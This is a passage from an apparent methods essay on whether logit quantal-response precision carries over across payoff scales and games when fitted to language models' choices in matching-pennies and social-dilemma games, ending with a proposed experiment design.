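Gemma 4's immediate answers as Row are less sensitive to beliefs. Foster's published shares imply that Gemma chose Top at least 99% of the time with a base prize of 10 dollars and k = 8. With a base prize of 100 dollars and k = 4, it chose Top exactly half the time, always following the listing order. If Gemma expected even odds, Top was better by 30 dollars in the first game and by 100 dollars in the second. No fixed λ can produce this pattern, even with a constant bias towards the first option. Gemma's choices depended on how large Row's top prize was compared with the other prizes.

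Many of Foster's other results could not have shown an effect. Several models chose Top in more than 97% of replies as Row at k = 4 and k = 8, which leaves almost no room for sharper play. At k = 2, they mostly followed the listing order. Haiku's choices as Column had room to change, so they give a rough sense of what the 4.4-point limit means. If a tenfold larger prize had raised its share of Right from 83.3% to 87.7%, the exponent e would be 0.91, still close to a fixed normalised precision.

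This is unsurprising given the reasons that models wrote down, such as a larger equilibrium probability or a smaller regret, because these comparisons come out the same when every prize is ten times as large. For scale to affect its choices, a model would have to check its work because the sum was large, or skip checking because it was small.

Risk aversion could explain the result only if r were close to 1, more than twice the human estimates. A researcher could check this by estimating r from choices between safe and risky options at a single prize level and comparing it with the exponent e from games at several levels. This analysis covers only hypothetical dollars in a prompt and games whose only equilibrium is mixed.

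### Which measure of payoff size to use

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number multiplies the payoff range, the standard deviation and the average gap in expected payoffs by that number. Any of these measures therefore works for comparing the same game at different stakes, but they produce different results for games with different payoff tables.

Suppose a prompt tells a model that a computer will play Left with probability 50%, Middle with 49% and Right with 1%. The model plays Row and earns:

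| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Top is better by 1 point on average. If the payoff for Top and Right is changed from 0 to 20, Top's advantage grows only to 1.2 points, because the computer rarely plays Right. But the payoff range grows from 4 to 20, and the standard deviation from 1.4 to 6.8.

With λ fixed at 1, the model should choose Top slightly more often, 77% of the time instead of 73%. If a researcher instead holds λ × range fixed, λ drops to 0.2 and the predicted rate falls to 56%, even though Top has become more attractive. Holding λ × standard deviation fixed also gives 56%.

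The average gap in expected payoffs avoids this problem but, unlike the range and standard deviation, depends on what the player believes. It also becomes useless if a researcher calculates it separately for each two-action decision. In that case λ × gap is the log odds of the better action, and holding it fixed predicts the same choice rate in every game. The average should therefore cover a whole battery of games, or all the games at one payoff scale, so that λ can still explain why mistakes are rarer at larger gaps.

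Haiku's choices as Row show both the benefit and the danger. The table assumes even odds.

| Measure for Haiku as Row | k = 4 | k = 8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ × base prize | 4.3 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| λ × payoff range | 12.8 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| λ × standard deviation of payoffs | 5.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| λ × gap in expected payoff | 4.3 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

The gap appears to give the most stable measure, but only because Haiku chose Top at similar rates in both games.

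Pechon-Elkins and Chun use a fourth measure. For each decision, they take the difference between the highest and lowest utility of the available actions, then average these differences over all the decisions a model faced. The measure accounts for how likely each outcome is, but adding a terrible action that nobody would choose increases it, even though the choice between the other actions is the same.

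I would report λ in its original units together with the average gap across the battery, and publish the payoff tables so others can apply a different measure.

### Response rules that ignore scale

Another approach is to replace the logit rule. Luce's ratio rule, in which an option's probability is its payoff divided by the total, gives the same answer when all payoffs are multiplied by 100. The 2018 introduction by Goeree and colleagues mentions a version with a precision parameter:

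P(a) = π(a)^λ / Σ π(b)^λ

Here λ has no units. With λ = 2, payoffs of 1 and 2 give probabilities of 20% and 80%, and so do payoffs of 100 and 200. This rule is the logit rule applied to the logarithm of expected payoffs, so the probabilities depend on percentage differences between payoffs.

The drawback of Luce's rule, as described earlier, is that it also responds to added constants. A researcher could easily test whether models do the same by adding a fixed participation fee to every cell. Foster's prizes don't test this because they are only scaled. Luce's rule also doesn't make Haiku's play as Row consistent, since Haiku's λ still falls by a factor of about three between k = 4 and k = 8 under even odds.

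Friedman proves that no regular quantal response function can keep choice probabilities the same both when payoffs are scaled and when a constant is added to them. With two actions, if added constants don't matter, the choice probability depends only on the payoff gap. If scaling doesn't matter either, shrinking the gap towards zero leaves the probability unchanged. But at a gap of zero the probability is one half, so it must be one half at every gap, which means the player ignores payoffs.

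A logit rule with λ divided by the range of the payoff table gives the same choice probabilities when every payoff is multiplied by the same positive number or has the same constant added. The proof does not apply to this rule because the probabilities depend on the whole table, including outcomes that almost never happen, and not only on the expected payoffs.

Friedman's alternative, noisy belief equilibrium, puts the noise in beliefs instead of actions. Each player draws a random belief about the opponent and then takes the best action for that belief. The player is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the chance of a given action. In asymmetric matching pennies, Row chooses Top whenever its belief about Left is above 1/k. The base prize does not appear in this condition, so scaling all payoffs has no effect. Raising k lowers the threshold and makes Top more common, which reproduces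 the own-payoff effect.

This matches the two main patterns in Foster's data, a strong response to k and almost none to the base prize. It also resembles how Gemini usually reasoned as Row, by comparing the probability of Left with 1/k. In human data, Friedman finds that noisy beliefs and logit QRE fit about equally well across games of similar scale, but noisy beliefs fit better when the scale varies.

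However, the theory has a serious weakness when applied to language models. A player who always takes the best action for some belief never chooses a dominated one, so a single cooperative choice in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma contradicts the theory. Friedman addresses this by letting players occasionally choose at random, but that can't explain a model that cooperates nearly all the time.

### Players who choose their own precision

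People may think harder when more is at stake. *Endogeneous quantal response equilibrium for normal form games* (Gressani, 2015) lets each player choose a level of rationality by weighing its benefit against the effort it takes. *Endogenous quantal response equilibrium* (Friedman, 2020) uses a similar model in which players first choose their values of λ and then play a logit equilibrium with those values. The ordinary model with a fixed λ is a limiting case.

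Consider a simple example with one decision. The better action is worth Δ more than the other, the player takes it with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−λΔ)), and each unit of λ costs c. The player chooses λ to maximise Δ·p − c·λ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ² · p · (1 − p) = c

With a gap of Δ = 1 and a cost of c = 0.1, the player chooses λ = 2.1 and takes the better action 89% of the time. If the gap grows to 10 and the cost stays the same, λ falls to 0.69, but the player takes the better action 99.9% of the time. The tenfold rise in payoffs cuts λ by a factor of three, which corresponds to an exponent e of about 0.5. If the gap is below 0.63, thinking isn't worth the cost, so the player sets λ to zero and chooses at random.

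λ can therefore fall while play becomes more careful, and only the choice rates show whether play has improved. The exact exponent depends on the cost function, which researchers can't observe in people.

Researchers can measure effort more directly in a reasoning model, by counting the tokens it writes before answering. Qwen3.8's replies were longer in Foster's lopsided games than in the symmetric one, often long enough to reach the original token limit, so the amount of reasoning varies with the payoff table. To find out whether it also varies with the stakes, a researcher could compare reply lengths at 10 and 1,000 dollars. If replies get longer but choices stay the same, the extra reasoning isn't improving precision. If neither changes, the model is probably not adjusting its effort to the stakes.

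## Predicting play in games the parameter was not fitted on

To test whether λ carries over, a researcher fits it to some games, then uses the same value to predict a model's choices in others. Jia et al. and Zhao et al. refitted their parameters in every game, so their results show only how well a formula can describe the choices it was fitted to.

### Scoring a prediction

The natural score is the log-likelihood of the new choices under the frozen λ. This score is hard to interpret on its own because it also depends on how many choices there are and how predictable they are. It helps to compare it with the log-likelihood under λ = 0, which predicts uniform random choice, and under the λ that best fits the new game.

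score = (frozen λ − uniform) / (refit − uniform)

Each term is a log-likelihood. A score of 100% means the frozen λ predicts play as well as a λ refitted to the new games. A score of 0% means it does no better than random guessing, and a negative score means it does worse.

The invented model chose Top in 35 of 50 answers at k = 4 and in 45 of 50 at k = 8. Its choices at k = 4 give λ = 0.85, which predicts 92.7% Top at k = 8. The log-likelihood of the 50 new choices is then −16.5, compared with −34.7 for uniform choice and −16.3 for a refit, so the score is 99%. A fixed-propensity baseline, which assumes the model still chooses Top 70% of the time, has a log-likelihood of −22.1 and scores 68%. λ does better here because it correctly predicts that the model will choose Top more often when Top is worth more.

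Foster's published shares allow the same calculation for six current models, which played Row after reasoning. The table shows how well each model's choices at k = 4 predict its choices at k = 8, using either λ or just how often the model chose Top. It assumes that Row expects Column to choose each action with equal probability.

| Model | Score of λ from k = 4 | Score of the k = 4 rate of Top |
|---|---|---|
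| Gemma 4 31B | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 92% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 71% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 66% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 11% | 94% |

For five of the six models, ignoring the payoffs gives the better prediction. At k = 8, these models made mistakes far more often than the logit rule predicts, and Haiku made the most mistakes. Gemini is the exception because the share of games in which it chose Top rose from 64% to 99%, and λ at least predicts a rise.

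This is a weak test of transfer, since the two games differ in only one prize and most models chose Top nearly every time in both. Row's real beliefs are also unknown. But a λ that doesn't carry over between games this similar is unlikely to carry over between very different ones.

The score can mislead when the new choices are close to random. Fitting Gemini's λ at k = 8 instead gives a score of −121% at k = 4. Gemini's rate at k = 4 is 64%, so even a refitted λ predicts only slightly better than uniform choice, and dividing by that small gain makes a modest error look large. Adding up the log-likelihoods over many games before dividing avoids this.

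The refit also has an unfair advantage if the researcher scores it on the same choices used to fit it. Fitting one extra parameter raises the log-likelihood by about half a unit by chance, which matters when a game has only a few dozen choices. The researcher can remove this advantage by refitting on half of the new game's choices and scoring all the predictions on the other half.

Some researchers add a lapse rate, a small probability that the player ignores payoffs and chooses at random. This reduces the penalty for rare mistakes at large payoff gaps. However, a lapse rate of 2.8% with an infinite λ fits Haiku's k = 4 choices perfectly and predicts the same 98.6% rate of Top at k = 8, just as the fixed-propensity baseline does. If adding lapses improves transfer, the researcher still has to check whether λ contributes anything.

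### Holding out choices, games and types of game

How hard the test is depends on what the researcher leaves out of the fit. If the fit and the test use different choices from the same game, a table of past choice rates will predict well without any theory. The bluffing comparison by Pechon-Elkins and Chun has the same limitation because all their games shared one set of payoffs.

Predicting play is harder when the fitting data leave out every choice from a given payoff table, because the researcher doesn't know how often people chose each option in that table and needs a rule that connects payoffs to choices. An early version of the work in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) divided the data by individual choice. Wright and Leyton-Brown later divided it by game because this protects better against overfitting, where a model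 learns accidental features of the data it was fitted to.

Even then, the test can be too easy if similar games remain in the fit. The partly altruistic player described earlier had a fitted λ of 0.5 in constant-sum games and 1.5 in games where both players always earn the same. Each value predicts the player's choice probabilities exactly in new games of its own type. But in a constant-sum game with a gap of 1 point, the player takes the better action 62% of the time, while the λ of 1.5 from the other type predicts 82%, which scores worse than predicting 50%. Only leaving a whole type of game out of the fit would expose the problem.

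Harder tests also need more games. A thousand choices from each of five games give very accurate choice rates for those games, but only five observations of how λ varies between games. For the same reason, a margin of error for the transfer score should come from resampling whole games, or whole types of game, rather than single choices.

### People in games left out of the fit

Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled ten published experiments, with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. The players played each game once, without practice. For every comparison, the researchers randomly divided the games into ten parts, fitted each theory to nine of them and predicted play in the tenth. They held out each part in turn, and ran the whole procedure on ten different random divisions. A payoff point was worth between 1 and 10 cents depending on the experiment, so they converted all payoffs to expected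 cents before fitting a common λ.

QRE predicted better than level-k and the cognitive hierarchy in about half of the data sets, and worse in the rest and in the pooled data. Models that combined limited reasoning with payoff-sensitive mistakes did best overall. For practical use, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend a quantal cognitive hierarchy with only two parameters. On the pooled data, they estimated an average of 1.12 steps of reasoning and a λ of 0.20 with payoffs measured in cents, which is a temperature of 5 cents.

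Under that model, the held-out choices were about 10^110 times as likely as under uniform choice. This is an average over the ten parts, each with roughly 1,390 choices, and is equivalent to a factor of 1.2 per choice. In a game with three actions, as most of these had, the model typically gave the chosen action a probability of about 40% instead of 33%. A single λ therefore improves predictions in new games, but most individual choices remain uncertain.

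The pooled data very precisely determine the single λ that best fits all the experiments together. Estimates from the separate experiments varied fairly widely, however, so the narrow interval around the pooled value doesn't mean that λ was the same in each.

Wright and Leyton-Brown also show that a good fit is poor evidence of transfer. A theory's rank on the fitted games matched its rank on the held-out games only 45% of the time. One eight-parameter version came fifth on the fitted games and fourteenth on the held-out ones. Yet only seven of the 24 relevant papers they found had tested predictions on data not used for fitting.

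*Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, a 2016 follow-up, points out that predictions from a quantal cognitive hierarchy also depend on how level-0 players behave, because everyone at a higher level responds to them. A test that applies a fitted λ to new games therefore has to keep the same assumption about level-0 play.

### Letting precision depend on the game

*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether a constant λ is good enough, in a much larger experiment. The data were 93,460 choices by 4,673 people in 2,416 two-by-two games, counting the two roles in a payoff table as separate games. Each person played 20 games once each, without feedback, for a bonus of up to 50 cents.

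Predictions for held-out games were scored on a scale similar to that of the transfer score. Predicting uniform choice scores 0%, and a neural network that predicts choice rates directly from the payoff table scores 100%. The network also has to predict games it has not seen, so its performance is easier to match than that of a refit to each new game.

| Theory | Score on held-out games |
|---|---|
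| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| QRE, one λ for all games | 76.5% |
| Level-1 reasoning with risk aversion, one λ | 82% |
| The same, with λ depending on the game | 91% |
| Level-2 reasoning, with the player's λ and the λ it expects of others both depending on the game | 96% |

For the last two rows, Zhu and colleagues trained a second neural network to predict λ from a payoff table instead of refitting λ to the new games. They therefore carried over a rule for λ rather than a single value, which halved the level-1 theory's shortfall.

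The improvement held in 500 newly generated games with about 1,000 new participants. The typical error in the predicted choice rate was 14 percentage points for the level-1 theory with a constant λ, and 11 points when λ depended on the game. Predictions of uniform choice were off by about 30 points in the original experiment.

Zhu and colleagues related the predicted λ to features of the payoff table to find out what makes people less precise. Precision was lower when the player's best possible payoff was far above the opponent's, when payoffs varied a lot, and when finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning. It was higher when one equilibrium gave both players their best possible payoff. Together, the selected features explained only a third of the variation in λ.

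Some of this variation may come from payoff size or concern about fairness rather than noise in the player's choices. Zhu and colleagues drew payoffs from ranges with maximums from 1 to 50 points, but the simple theories used the same λ per point throughout. A larger maximum payoff went with a lower λ, so dividing λ by a measure of payoff size might capture part of the improvement without a neural network. Inequality had the strongest effect, which could partly reflect concern about fairness. The study excluded games with only a mixed equilibrium, so it did not test asymmetric matching pennies.

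These experiments test predictions of many people's average play, in which individual differences can cancel out. A language model's answers all come from one system, so evidence about individuals is more relevant, but that evidence is mixed. Wright and Leyton-Brown cite several experiments in which people's apparent depth of reasoning was surprisingly stable, but Kader and Lee cite Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) as showing that a person's strategic reasoning can differ between games.

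### When a theory helps with transfer

A theory with few parameters may predict familiar cases less accurately than a flexible algorithm and still do better in unfamiliar ones. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, using lotteries instead of games. Their data, from 14 papers, gave the guaranteed amount that each person in 44 groups considered as good as a given lottery. They fitted each method to one group and used it to predict another.

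Two of the methods were economic theories. Expected utility has one parameter here, for risk aversion, and cumulative prospect theory has four, including some for how people distort probabilities. The other two were machine-learning algorithms. Within a single group, the algorithms predicted slightly better in 38 of the 44 cases, and the average error of prospect theory was 1.06 times that of a random forest, an algorithm that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

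The order reversed when the methods were fitted on one group and tested on another. Andrews and colleagues divided each prediction error by the smallest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted to the new group. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. In the worst cases, moving to a new group increased the random forest's prediction error far more than prospect theory's.

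This seems to be because the groups faced different lotteries. In 30 of the groups, people evaluated nearly the same 27 lotteries, and for those groups the theories and the algorithms transferred about equally well. Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with a person who considers an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing to be worth 3 dollars. Expected utility, fitted to that one answer, predicts that the person will value a lottery with a 10% chance of 20 dollars and a 90% chance of 10 dollars at about 10.80 dollars. A decision tree trained on the same answer predicts 3 dollars again.

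Predicting one language model's play in new games requires transfer to new questions rather than new people. A theory should help with this kind of transfer, but only if it describes the new cases correctly. In the Haiku example, the logit rule makes a specific prediction about what happens when the gap triples, and that prediction is wrong. The fixed rate of Top does better because it doesn't extrapolate. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, a later overview (2025), cautions that it is still unclear how broadly the advantage of economic theories applies.

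### Language models in three social dilemmas

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) took parameters fitted on one game and applied them to another for three open-weight models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three games with a scripted partner. In the public goods game, contributions benefit both players, but the contributor gets back less than they put in. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose some of their tokens if they contribute too little. In the common-pool game, the players draw on a shared resource that can collapse.

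Each game lasted one to five rounds. In every round, the model received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10. The prompt included the partner's rule, such as copying the model's previous choice, so the researchers did not have to guess the model's beliefs. For each game, they created 500 scenarios with different payoffs, partners and lengths. They ran 100 of these ten times each and the other 400 once.

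They also gave the models 24 different personas, such as someone who cares only about the environment, or equally about both players' earnings. For each combination of model, persona and game, they fitted two groups of parameters. The preference weights apply to the model's own tokens, the partner's tokens, inequality and an environmental outcome. The behavioural parameters are a precision β in a logit rule, a lapse rate, a tendency to repeat the previous choice, a discount on future rounds, and the share of decisions made by looking only one round ahead.

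When Abels and colleagues moved to a new game, they kept both groups of parameters fixed, including precision, and recalculated only the value of each action under the new rules. They always divided utility by the 10-token endowment, so payoffs had the same scale in every game. They did not adjust for the range of payoffs in each scenario because they wanted one precision to apply to all of them. The transfer is therefore genuine, but it covers only games with the same endowment and provides little evidence about much larger or smaller payoffs.

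β is also not quite the λ of a simple logit rule. The weights on tokens, inequality and the environment add up to one, so a model that cares about several things gives its own tokens less weight. With β = 20, a model that cares only about its own tokens has a λ of 2 per token. If half of its concern goes to the environment, its λ is 1 per token at the same β. A stable β could thus go with an unstable λ, or the reverse.

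The frozen parameters predicted the model's choice at least as often as the benchmark did, except in transfers to the common-pool game for Qwen and from the common-pool game to the public goods game for Muse. They also gave the observed choices a higher likelihood than the benchmark did in every transfer. Parameters fitted on the collective-risk game predicted play in each of the other two games better than parameters fitted on the remaining game did, for all three models and on all six measures of accuracy.

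These results are less informative about precision than they look, because the benchmark was a player who pursues the persona's intended priorities almost without error (β = 10,000). If that player cares only about its own tokens, each choice that gives up a single token lowers the log-likelihood by about 1,000. Predicting uniform choice among the 11 actions lowers it by only 2.4 per choice. Almost any prediction that allows for mistakes will therefore beat this benchmark on likelihood, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that its near-determinism explains most of the difference. Their transfer comparison includes neither uniform choice nor a refit on the new game, so the transfer score can't be calculated from it.

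The share of correctly predicted choices doesn't have this weakness, but it hardly depends on β. Raising or lowering β changes how likely the best action is, but usually doesn't change which action is most likely. Good accuracy therefore suggests that the preference weights carried over. To test whether β carried over, a researcher would keep the preference weights frozen and compare the original β with one refitted to the new game.

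The personas may also account for much of the successful transfer. The transfer results average over 23 personas, and each persona's instructions were the same in every game. A model told to care only about equality will probably pursue equality in all three games, and the fitted weights will reflect that. The results are useful to someone who deploys a model with fixed instructions, but they don't show that a model has stable tendencies without such instructions.

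Abels and colleagues also fitted the same preference weights, along with a precision and a lapse rate, to 15 tests of preferences, ten established and five designed for the study. In these tests, the model chooses between allocations of tokens and no other player makes a decision. Without a persona, all three models weighted the other person's tokens about as heavily as their own in the tests but gave the partner's tokens almost no weight in the games. Parameters from the tests predicted lower earnings for the model than it achieved in the final rounds of the games, where planning ahead no longer mattered. Parameters fitted to simple, isolated choices can thus fail to predict play in games even when the utility function and the units are the same.

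### An experiment on one-shot games

Abels and colleagues carried over eight free parameters at once, mostly in games with several rounds. A direct test for one-shot games would carry over only λ, held fixed, and use many payoff tables. The following design would be large enough to give a clear answer.

The battery needs 240 games, made up of 20 types with 12 new payoff tables each. Most of the types could come from the 144-type classification that Zhu and colleagues used to sort their two-by-two games. A few types should have three actions or only a mixed equilibrium. Within each type, half of the prompts would state the opponent's probabilities. For the other half, which would leave them open, the researcher would fix an assumption about beliefs before collecting data. The payoff gaps should range from about half the model's temperature to four times it, so each model needs a small pilot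 to estimate its temperature.

Each game would get 48 replies, four for each of 12 prompt versions that rotate labels and listing order. That makes 11,520 replies per model. Repeating three games of each type with payoffs ten times smaller and ten times larger would add 5,760, for a total of 17,280, twice what Foster collected from each open-weight model at a single setting.

The number of types matters more than the number of replies. If the logarithm of λ varies between types with a standard deviation of 0.3, a researcher with data from 20 types could estimate that standard deviation as between roughly 0.15 and 0.4. With ten types, the researcher could not rule out that λ is the same in all of them. Twenty types are also enough for a guarantee that Andrews and colleagues prove. If the researcher fits λ to one type at a time and predicts each of the others, the error in a new type will be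 no larger than the largest of these errors with a probability of at least 19/21, or about 90%, assuming the new type comes from the same pool as the other 20.

The main test would compare λ with a baseline that predicts the same chance of the better action in every game. This baseline uses the direction of the payoff gap but not its size, so λ can predict better only if larger gaps lead to fewer mistakes. If the logit rule held exactly, λ would improve on the baseline's log-likelihood by about 0.06 units per choice, and a dozen held-out games would usually be enough to detect that. If the improvement were half as large, with a standard deviation between games of 0.1, the test would need about 90 games. The 240 games are enough for that even when the researcher analyses prompts with and without stated probabilities separately. A second baseline should predict each choice from the model's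 past rate of choosing recognisable kinds of action, such as the cooperative one or the one with the largest prize.

When fitting λ, the researcher would first leave out a tenth of the games at a time, then one whole type at a time. For the rescaled games, the researcher would use the fitted value to make two predictions, one holding λ constant and the other holding constant the product of λ and the average payoff gap. At ten times the payoffs, these predictions differ so much that 60 games are more than enough to tell them apart. It would also be worth testing a simple rule that sets λ for each game, perhaps from the number of actions and the spread of payoffs, since letting λ depend on the game greatly improved predictions of people's play.

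If the study includes several models, the researcher could also check whether their ranking by λ in one half of the game types predicts their ranking in the other half. Even if λ predicts play poorly in absolute terms, it might still show which of two models follows payoffs more closely, and that might be enough for someone choosing between them.
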